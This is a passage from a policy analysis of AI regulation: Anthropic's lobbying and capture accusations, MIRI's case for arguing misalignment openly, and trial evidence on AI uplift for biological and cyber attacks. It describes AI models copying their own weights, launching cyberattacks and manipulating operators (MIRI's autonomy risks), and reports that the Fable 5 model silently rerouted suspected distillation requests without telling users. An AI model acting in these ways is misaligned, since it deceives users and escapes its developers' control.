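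Anthropic's chief executive answered the attack more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that the company would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, and that it had no reason to harm startups because tens of thousands of them were working with it.

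The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 crushes small companies. The point about customers is weaker, since startups that buy access to Claude usually aren't trying to build a rival to it. Even given both answers, Anthropic may still gain something from the law. It had been publishing a safety policy for two years when SB 53 passed, so a duty to publish one was probably less of a burden for it than for a large competitor without one.

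In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious software flaws, and gave access only to about 40 selected companies. Small (2026) reports that Sacks and other critics again called this regulatory capture. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling shelters from it, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its commercial interests should discount his criticism as well.

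Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) presents the same decision as public-spirited. Anthropic had briefed the government and worked with other companies to repair the flaws. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, compares the company to a boy who cries wolf while trying to sell shares in a wolf business. Ingram adds that a wolf does eventually arrive in the fable, which people who bring it up tend to forget.

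Sacks had left the White House post by August, but he repeated the charge on a podcast. Amodei then wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers, itself included, and favor smaller ones. Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, and that models would queue for approval while China pressed ahead. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, compares AI regulation to restaurant hygiene rules. Big chains probably find those rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. If Kahn is right, an advantage for large companies is a drawback to consider when deciding whether a rule is worthwhile, but it isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary.

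In October 2026 a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked. According to Politico's description, quoted by Merchant (2026) in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Merchant, who objects to AI companies writing their own laws, dismisses the bill as a bad joke. Mowshowitz (2026), who wants stronger safety rules, attacks it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language.

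The bill's list includes loss of control, so the bill doesn't use the threat of hackers and terrorists to hide that concern. The same is true of the executive order, SB 53 and the European code. This is the most direct answer to the charge that supporters of AI rules hide their fear of misalignment, but it doesn't rebut the claim that Anthropic is after profit.

The accusers have suspected plans to ban open models, censor speech and protect large companies. These plans could overlap, but someone who finds all three suspicions equally convincing probably hasn't looked closely at the evidence for any of them.

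### When the motive matters

A bad motive doesn't make an argument false. The condition mM + aA > C compares the losses a measure prevents with its cost, and its supporters' hidden motives aren't part of that comparison. A roofer who says a roof is about to leak wants to be paid to fix it, but the homeowner can still check the claim by inspecting the roof.

People with no interest in misalignment have also acted on misuse. The senators' 2024 framework left out loss of control but still adopted the executive order's compute threshold. In June 2026, as Kahn notes, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. The opinion blog flyingpenguin's *Why We Need a Separation of AI Church and State* names Sacks as one of three officials behind that decision, all of whom spoke gravely about the danger. If so, Sacks was alarmed enough to help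 take Anthropic's product off the market, even though he had accused the company of fear-mongering. He can't plausibly be suspected of using cyber risk as a pretext for acting on misalignment.

The same episode shows why motives sometimes matter. According to flyingpenguin, the administration relied on a report by Amazon researchers that almost nobody else could read, and said it had "proof" but declined to describe it. Katie Moussouris, the one outside expert who had read the report, thought the administration's response was wildly out of proportion to what the report contained. People who couldn't read it had to decide how far to trust the officials, so it was reasonable to ask what the officials wanted.

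An example with invented numbers shows how much a developer's incentives can matter. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer has tested the model privately and would announce a danger 90% of the time if the model were dangerous. If the model were safe, a scrupulous developer would raise a false alarm only 5% of the time, whereas a developer that profits from fear might do so 60% of the time. After a warning, the outsider can calculate the probability that the model is dangerous by dividing the chance of a true alarm by the chance of any alarm. The result is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%, for the scrupulous developer and 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%, for the one that profits from fear.

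Now suppose an independent laboratory tests the model and also finds it dangerous. Its test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, regardless of who built them.

| Developer | False alarms about safe models | Chance of danger after the warning | Chance of danger after the independent test agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrupulous | 5% | 82% | 99% |
| Profits from fear | 60% | 27% | 87% |

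Before the independent test, how seriously the outsider should take the warning depends almost entirely on the developer's motive. Afterwards, the outsider should take the danger seriously whatever the motive. Even the self-interested warning raised the estimate from 20% to 27%, so Newport goes a little too far in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* in suggesting that people "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone can verify them, though he is right to be wary of unverified claims.

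When Anthropic announced Mythos, outsiders had no independent way to check its claims about the model, as Neowin complained. That improved within months. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. These findings partly support both Anthropic and Altman, and reaching them didn't require knowing either one's motives.

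Claims about biological risk are harder to check. A commenter who worked at SecureBio defended the researchers in the 2023 dispute by arguing that some of their evidence, such as a realistic way for an amateur to make a deadly virus, would be dangerous to publish. The essay's author replied that an organisation asking for laws based on secret information must meet an unusually high standard, and should show as much of its reasoning as it can and pay trusted people who disagree with it to work on joint studies. This seems right, and it would also protect the researchers, because a sceptic who was worried after seeing the secret evidence would be more persuasive than colleagues with the same funder.

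Motive also matters when part of a measure serves only an unstated aim. One way to find such a part is to ask of each clause whether a person who cared only about misuse would keep it. That person would keep a duty to report tests of hacking ability, and would probably keep rules on securing model weights against theft. But they would strike out a clause in a cybercrime bill that made developers check whether their models resist having their goals changed. If the sponsors had defended the whole bill as a measure against hackers, the charge of pretext would be correct about that clause, and opponents would have a reason to distrust the rest. Under the European code, developers should also consider this tendency, but that deceives no one because the code gives loss of control as a reason.

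Anthropic made a mistake of this sort with Fable 5. The system passed requests on risky subjects to a weaker model and told the user. It also passed on requests that looked like distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a more powerful one, but it didn't tell the user. Researchers saw this as an attempt to hamstring open-source AI, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. One argument for limiting distillation is that a copy could be misused, since it could keep the original's hacking skills and lose its safeguards. But limiting distillation also protects Anthropic from competitors, and hiding the switch gave critics good reason to suspect that this was the purpose.

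## The objection that misalignment should be argued for openly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) complains that too many people who warn about AI play down the danger, whereas Sacks and Cruz complained that such people exaggerate it. MIRI thinks AI is on course to cause a catastrophe, quite possibly human extinction, mainly because nobody will be able to control the most capable systems. It wants people who agree to tell politicians so, instead of talking about terrorists and hoping that the resulting law also helps prevent a loss of control.

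MIRI also takes misuse seriously. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two MIRI researchers, lists misuse among four routes to catastrophe, along with loss of control, war between great powers and lasting authoritarian rule. MIRI objects to using misuse as a substitute for the other three.

### What MIRI asked the senators to change

In May 2024, a month after Romney, Reed, Moran and King published their framework, MIRI sent Romney's office five pages of comments. MIRI called the framework "an excellent first step" and praised the senators for stressing international coordination. It then asked them to add to the framework the danger that very capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe even when the people using them meant well.

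MIRI's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft hadn't intended or expected this, and the harm was minor. MIRI argued that developers understand too little about how such systems work internally, including any goals they may have developed, to predict how they will behave in new situations. As models become more capable and act more independently, unexpected behavior of this kind should do more damage. The Bing case is good evidence that developers can't always predict what their models will do, but poor evidence that a model has goals of its own, since a chatbot can produce a threat just by imitating threatening text.

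MIRI mainly asked for a requirement to test models for what it called risks from model autonomy, such as a model launching a cyberattack to get resources or information, copying its own weights to another computer, or manipulating the people operating it. A model that would be of no use to terrorists could pass the senators' licensing test and still do any of these things while working for an honest user. MIRI admitted that autonomy is harder to test than misuse.

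It also recommended that developers run these tests during development as well as before release. Testing before release is usually early enough to catch misuse risks, because outsiders can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it. But a misaligned model might do harm while the developer is still training it or while employees are trying it out.

MIRI's request about security had the same basis. The framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), called for cybersecurity standards "to ensure models are not leaked prematurely or stolen". MIRI wanted standards that also treat the model as a possible intruder that may already have access to the company's network. MIRI expected protection against theft to help with both problems at first, but warned that specialised defences would be slow and expensive to build. Companies should therefore start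 building them well before tests show that a model could escape.

### What the bill did instead

Seven months later the senators introduced their U.S. Senate bill, which limited its scope more strictly than the framework had. It would have created an office to review models before release, but barred that office from requiring tests for any risks except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber ones. The tests had to compare a model with a "baseline risk", defined as a person's ability to create one of these threats without the model. That is a sensible way to measure uplift, but it doesn't work for a model acting on its own, because there is no person to compare.

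The bill defined deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could have used a model internally for as long as it liked without triggering a review. The bill partly met MIRI's request on timing by requiring standards for adversarial testing during development and training, but these standards too could address only the listed risks.

Hacking was on the list, and an ambitious official might have argued that this covered a model's tendency to break into networks without being told to. It would have been much harder to argue that the list covered a model's resistance to being shut down.

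The sponsors advertised the bill's narrow scope. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the Office of Senator Hassan says the bill "deals exclusively" with the five threats. Perhaps the senators considered MIRI's request and rejected it, or perhaps they thought a longer list would lose them votes. Either way, MIRI had asked early, politely and in detail, and the bill included an explicit ban on the kind of test MIRI wanted.

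### The argument from candour

The bill illustrates MIRI's worry that legislators who have heard mainly about misuse will write rules for misuse and fund the staff to enforce them. It required the head of the new office to have a background in national security, and the staff to have expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Such an office would naturally judge its success by whether it had made weapons and cyberattacks less likely. As in the earlier example about DNA synthesis, it might lose its funding once those threats looked manageable.

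MIRI published its *2024 Communications Strategy* twelve days after the letter to Romney. Its objective is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It fears that ordinary politics will grind most laws "down into ineffective compromises", and it thinks politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned AI could kill everyone, including their own children. It says other organisations privately agree but give the public a "watered-down version of the message". MIRI accepts that bluntness may lose it some invitations in the short term, but expects a reputation for straight talk to matter more.

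MIRI favours a worldwide shutdown, but its letter to Romney never mentions one. MIRI told the senators plainly about its main worry, a significant chance of an existential disaster, yet asked for tests and audits that fall far short of a shutdown. It was commenting on someone else's proposal, which is a normal reason to ask for less. Still, the letter suggests that even MIRI finds it useful to be candid about the danger while asking for something modest.

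Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks that modest requests can arouse suspicion. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which MIRI published in mid-2025, he discusses SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to talk explicitly about extinction and to write stronger rules. He asks why people who really believed that AI might kill everyone would propose annual reports. He thinks this mismatch made it easy for politicians such as Cruz and J.D. Vance to treat AI rules as ordinary meddling in a promising industry.

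Soares describes a dinner where others were urged to speak their minds to an elected official but only suggested that AI might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and described AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The official had evidently heard the argument already. But an official who accepts dinner with people worried about AI is hardly typical. Soares also reports that members of Congress who praised MIRI's forthcoming book in private wouldn't endorse it in public. They seem to have thought that speaking openly would hurt them.

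Using misuse to justify measures against misalignment can damage trust, as a dispute about the British campaign group ControlAI shows. The group now lobbies openly about extinction, but it used to campaign against deepfakes, which are fake images and recordings made with AI. In February 2026 a critic who also fears misaligned AI guessed that the deepfakes campaign had been a bad-faith attempt to slow AI down. ControlAI's defender denied that the campaign was misleading. Whoever is right, someone who shared the group's main concern still doubted its sincerity after it had changed course.

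### Is stressing misuse dishonest?

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares says that hiding a fear of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) behind bioterrorism is "not honest" and that people are good at noticing. Leahy and Gabe had made a similar complaint after talking to researchers, investors and politicians about pausing AI development. They found that too many of these people planned to avoid outright lies while being "tactical" about what they said.

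Supporters of the misuse-first strategy can reply that giving one true reason is not lying. Someone who favours a cycle lane because it would reduce pollution can tell shopkeepers that it would bring customers, if that is true. Likewise, a campaigner who thinks misuse alone justifies a law may say so without also explaining misalignment to everyone. This seems right unless a legislator asks whether misuse is the campaigner's main worry. Dodging that question would mislead the legislator, and it would also be a foolish risk, because many people in this field have published their views.

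Soares doesn't insist on separating the two subjects. The supplement concedes that there "isn't zero overlap" between them, and that pointing it out can win support for work on smarter-than-human AI. A campaigner could therefore present misuse as sufficient reason for a test and misalignment as a reason to extend it. That would answer most of the objection about honesty, but the extension might frighten off legislators who would have voted for the test alone.

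### Passing a narrow law first

The practical reply to MIRI is that a narrow law gives its supporters something to build on. It creates an office staffed by people who understand AI and gets companies used to sharing test results. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed the senators' bill on these grounds. Its president, Brad Carson, called the bill "a bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress" in ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. Romney then retired and the bill lapsed, so it provided no test of this argument.

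MIRI has sometimes accepted measures that cover only misuse at first. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, asked for comments on draft guidance about managing misuse. MIRI replied in September that it was "excited" to see the guidance, acknowledged that it covered only malicious users, and said it looked forward to later guidance on accidents and misalignment. It also worried that if developers learned to use weak arguments to show that they had met a misuse threshold, the same style of argument might become standard for misalignment, where it would be even less valid.

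One of the drafters of SB 1047 also disagreed with Soares about why the bill failed, and thought it was slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been a little weaker. In a later online discussion, another critic asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stricter. Soares recalled expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, and admitted that this memory might be hindsight. The disagreement was partly about goals, since the critics wanted a law while Soares wanted legislators to understand the problem.

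MIRI's best answer to the launchpad idea, made in the supplement, is that there may not be years to spare for leading people from familiar problems up to superintelligence, and no second chance if the first response is too slow. Laws do often expand, but commonly after a disaster. Congress's 1906 law on food and drugs mainly targeted adulterated and mislabelled products. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Someone who expects smaller AI accidents to come first, with time to respond, has much less reason to give up a narrow law that could pass now.

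### What would settle it

The disagreement depends partly on the chance that a broad law passes and the chance that legislators widen a narrow one in time. Nobody has measured either well. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a law designed for misuse removes 5% of the expected loss from misalignment and a broader law removes 20%. Suppose also that the narrow bill has a 50% chance of passing. If nobody ever widens it, its expected reduction is 2.5%, and the broad bill does better if its chance of passing is above 12.5%. If legislators who pass the narrow law have a 60% chance of widening it in time, the expected reduction rises to 7%, and the broad bill needs a chance above 35%. These figures leave out misuse, so anyone who also cares about misuse should want the broad bill to have better odds than these before risking the narrow one.

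There are few tests of whether measures against misuse get widened to cover misalignment, and the results are mixed. The senators' plan added radiological threats between the framework and the bill, but not misalignment. NIST went further in a request for comments on the security of AI agents, which included questions about models that no attacker had tampered with but that might cause harm through "misaligned objectives". It had gathered more than 80 substantive comments by March 2026, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). NIST was asking about misalignment within two years of drafting guidance on misuse, but it did so in a separate project, and a request for comments doesn't oblige companies to do anything. California's SB 53 is a poor test because it covered loss of control from the start.

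Evidence for the open approach has similar gaps. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's lobbying plan, reports that the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers about extinction in just over a year and that 112 backed its campaign. Experts had wrongly told the group that politicians wouldn't listen. But a commenter counted only about 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters, and of the five the commenter looked up, only one seemed to have spoken about superintelligence. Politicians risk very little by signing a statement, and ControlAI hadn't yet turned the signatures into a law.

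Since the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, members of Congress have talked about control far more openly. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill has support from both parties, and the Department of Homeland Security would give the order (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). By September there were bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley then used a hearing to propose making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, although much of his party and the White House opposed new rules (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

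These proposals are new bills rather than extensions of misuse laws, which counts somewhat against the launchpad theory. They also came after an incident, so they are weak evidence on whether frank warnings would have worked without one. MIRI can fairly point out that its 2024 letter listed a model launching a cyberattack among the dangers. A campaigner who had spent those two years talking only about terrorists couldn't claim to have warned anyone of this. Yet LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the senators at Hawley's hearing wanted to know how rogue agents would fuel future cyberattacks. Their existing concern about hacking may have made it easier for them to take misalignment seriously.

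A better test would randomly assign legislative staff to briefings on misuse, on misalignment or on both, and then ask them all about two versions of a draft bill, one with a duty to run propensity evaluations and one without. If staff briefed only on misuse supported the duty almost as often as the others, MIRI would have less reason to worry. If they rejected it as irrelevant, campaigners who want the duty would have to argue openly that misalignment justifies it.

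## Whether the misuse evidence can carry the measures alone

A law justified only by misuse has to prevent enough misuse to justify its cost, without counting any benefit from reducing misalignment. The hacking law in the earlier example did so easily, but only because the example assumed a $100 billion loss. That figure was invented, and nobody has a trustworthy one to replace it. The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from experiments on whether AI helps people plan an attack or work in a laboratory, while the evidence on cyber operations now includes real attacks. A government can't use evidence about hacking to justify a rule on biology, so it has to make the case for each separately.

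### Planning an attack with early chatbots

In a much-cited 2023 exercise, students asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic, but there was no comparison group. The researchers still concluded that chatbots would make pandemic pathogens "widely accessible", as Peppin, Reuel and colleagues recount in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025).

RAND researchers added the missing comparison in 2024. They divided 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and chatbots into 15 teams and asked each team to plan a biological attack. They randomly gave each team either the internet alone or the internet plus a chatbot from summer 2023. The teams with a chatbot did not produce significantly more viable plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference,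 chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Useless chatbots would be expected to produce such a result, but with only 15 teams, moderately useful ones might too.

OpenAI ran a larger comparison with 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates. GPT-4 gave them at most a mild gain in accuracy, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't give enough detail for outsiders to judge the result.

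Peppin and colleagues, several of whom worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral AI, reviewed these four studies and concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. Three of the four involved the same contractor. All four dealt with information and planning, which come early in an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skills, and then has to release the pathogen effectively. The review cites an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

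This was a fair summary of what researchers knew about chatbots from 2023 and early 2024. It was less useful as reassurance, because a few small studies can easily miss a real effect. The estimate of 30,000 people isn't entirely reassuring either, since the main worry about AI is that it will increase that number, and nobody had yet tested whether it could.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran that test with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a real laboratory for four hours a day and worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,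 with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Both groups received safety training but no other instruction in the laboratory work, and they had to pick their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The chatbot group did somewhat better at keeping cells alive (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The chatbots often supplied wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

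Sceptics can cite this trial as the best evidence that hands-on skill remains a barrier, and they'd be right about mid-2025 chatbots and beginners. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing. When they pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

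The result is also hard to extrapolate to terrorists because their setting would differ from the participants'. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would have to build or get into. But they could use the chatbots only during sessions and had no expert friend to consult.

### The same generation of chatbots, at a keyboard

Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies training data, and SecureBio ran a trial with much the same chatbots and got a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with chatbots also outscored experts on three of the four tests for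 which the researchers had expert scores. That comparison was not quite even, because the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

Two other findings may matter more than the headline number. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the chatbots' safeguards. The chatbots also often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that novices might have done better by leaving more of the work to the AI.

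Since the models were so similar, the tasks probably explain most of the difference between the two trials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a scholarly review from September 2026, similarly concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. If so, both trials studied people who were unlikely to gain the most from AI.

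### Planning an attack with newer models

Studies of newer models have not settled the matter. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, which Amazon ran with the firm Nemesys Insights, 527 non-experts planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. About 140 worked on biology. Most participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some had an unreleased AI model from the start, some used it on a second day to improve a plan they had already written, and others never had it.

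The researchers found material uplift only for radiological weapons, the category that includes the dirty bomb in Korda's chatbot test. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. A model could therefore give real help with biology without meeting this standard. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology cases, even though the plans did not improve enough to count.

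The radiological result led Amazon to retrain the model and update its filters, and the model then no longer exceeded the limits. This is useful evidence about capability evaluations in general, because a test revealed a problem that the developer fixed before release. The evidence would be better if someone other than the developer had run the test.

| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
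|---|---|---|---|
| Student exercise (2023) | 9 to 12 | Finding out how to cause a pandemic | No comparison |
| RAND (2024) | 45, in 15 teams | Planning a biological attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI (2024) | 100 | Written tasks about creating a biological threat | Mild gain at most, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
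| Gupta and colleagues | 527, about 140 in biology | Planning an attack | No material gain in biology |

Developers have also begun to compare new models with models that are already public. Before releasing its Beam model, the company Reflection tested whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an open model that anyone could already download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work. The comparison makes sense for a company deciding about one release, since people could still use Kimi K3 if Beam were withheld. As a general rule, however, it could let the risk grow with each release. If ten successive models each helped novices 10% more than the one before, every one might pass when compared with its predecessor, but the last would help about 2.6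 times as much as the model they started from.

### How far the biology evidence reaches

The case for worrying about AI and biology is clearly stronger than it was in 2023. A controlled trial has now shown a large advantage on computer-based problems, and a laboratory trial gave tentative evidence of a modest one. Models have also improved a good deal since mid-2025. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports that model scores on its index, which combines several biology tests, have kept rising. A reader of that post asked how anyone could show that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, and none of these studies gives a good answer.

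It is also unclear whether a lack of knowledge is what prevents attacks. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, who counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Most of the experts interviewed for the article worried more about a disgruntled specialist than a beginner, and the newest trials provide little evidence about specialists.

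Supporters of regulation can still argue from the size of the possible loss. Suppose that testing models for biological risk costs the industry $200 million a year, an invented figure. If an attack would do as much damage as COVID-19, which cost $13.8 trillion in the estimate Karnofsky cites, the tests would be worth their cost if they and the safeguards they prompted cut the yearly chance of such an attack by at least one in 69,000. That seems a modest requirement. If the rules also delayed useful models at a cost of $50 billion a year, the cut would have to be about one in 276, which is much harder to believe on present evidence.

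This is a reasonable way to think about rare disasters, but it creates a problem for the misuse-first strategy, whose supporters appeal to misuse because the evidence is firmer. Here they are multiplying a very large loss by a small probability that nobody has measured, as people also do when they argue about misalignment. A legislator who accepts that reasoning for a pandemic has little reason to reject it for AI systems that escape control, and one who dismisses it as speculation will dismiss both arguments. The biology case still has one advantage, because researchers can improve the estimate by testing novices in a laboratory.

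Cheaper alternatives also weaken the misuse argument for regulating AI models. Companies that make DNA to order could check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, but in early 2026 American law didn't require them to. David Manheim, who studies biological risk, told Transformer that the "vast majority" of useful precautions have nothing to do with AI. If screening orders would stop most of the attacks that a law on AI models would stop, the law's added benefit is limited to stopping the rest.

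### Cyber operations

The cyber evidence also began with tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

Mythos's advantage in finding new flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic was offering selected organisations up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. In curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false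 alarms.

None of this showed that criminals were doing more damage. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that a month after the launch, some security specialists thought the public reaction was overblown. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in attacks over the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) notes that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, even though software companies were finding far more of them.

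Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using programs that let an AI agent probe a network, learn from each failed attempt and try again. Security teams originally built such programs to test their own defences. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they exploited only familiar weaknesses and the tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. It thought ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

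AI can give attackers a great deal of uplift without teaching them anything new. Suppose a gang used to try to break into 100 companies a month and succeeded with two. If AI agents let it try 1,000 for the same money, and the same share are vulnerable, it will break into 20, ten times as many as before.

A stronger objection, similar to the point about DNA orders, is that good practice would stop these attacks. Governments might prevent more harm by making companies fix old weaknesses than by regulating AI developers. But companies have knowingly tolerated these weaknesses for years, so they probably won't all fix them now.

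American agencies reported the same trend. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure. (The FBI calls AI "super intelligence" because a presidential order requires the term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) That week the US cybersecurity agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but neither agency gave a number.

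Meanwhile, the strongest models could do far more than the NCSC was seeing in real attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into it without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never did. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats this kind of progress as a reason for every organisation to reconsider its risks.

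Unlike the biology case, the cyber case has victims, but there is still no good estimate of the losses, or of how many attacks would have failed or never started without AI.

### Released, unreleased and downloadable models

Attacks that use models already on the market justify duties that apply while a model is in use. A developer can report attacks to the authorities, close the attackers' accounts and track down illegal resellers of access. The same attacks are weaker grounds for holding back a model that nobody outside the company has used. For that, officials need to show that the next model would increase the risk, which takes a test like AISI's. Such forecasts are now fairly good in cyber security, but in biology they depend on inferring from test scores what people could do in a laboratory, which is uncertain.

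Open models complicate this further. The NCSC said the attacks cost little because hackers could pair their tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", meaning people who sell on access to a developer's paid service. A developer can try to catch the resellers, but once someone has downloaded an open model, the developer can't close the account, read the requests or restore a safeguard that the user has removed. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain and three allies had concluded by June that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands.

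The tools spread in the same way. Artex, the one that most concerned the FBI, appeared in July 2026 as a free program for security testing, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub, the main code-sharing site, on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet by late November, about 90% of which first turned up after the removal. Some belonged to researchers rather than criminals. Artex isn't a model, so a law about AI models would not apply to it directly.

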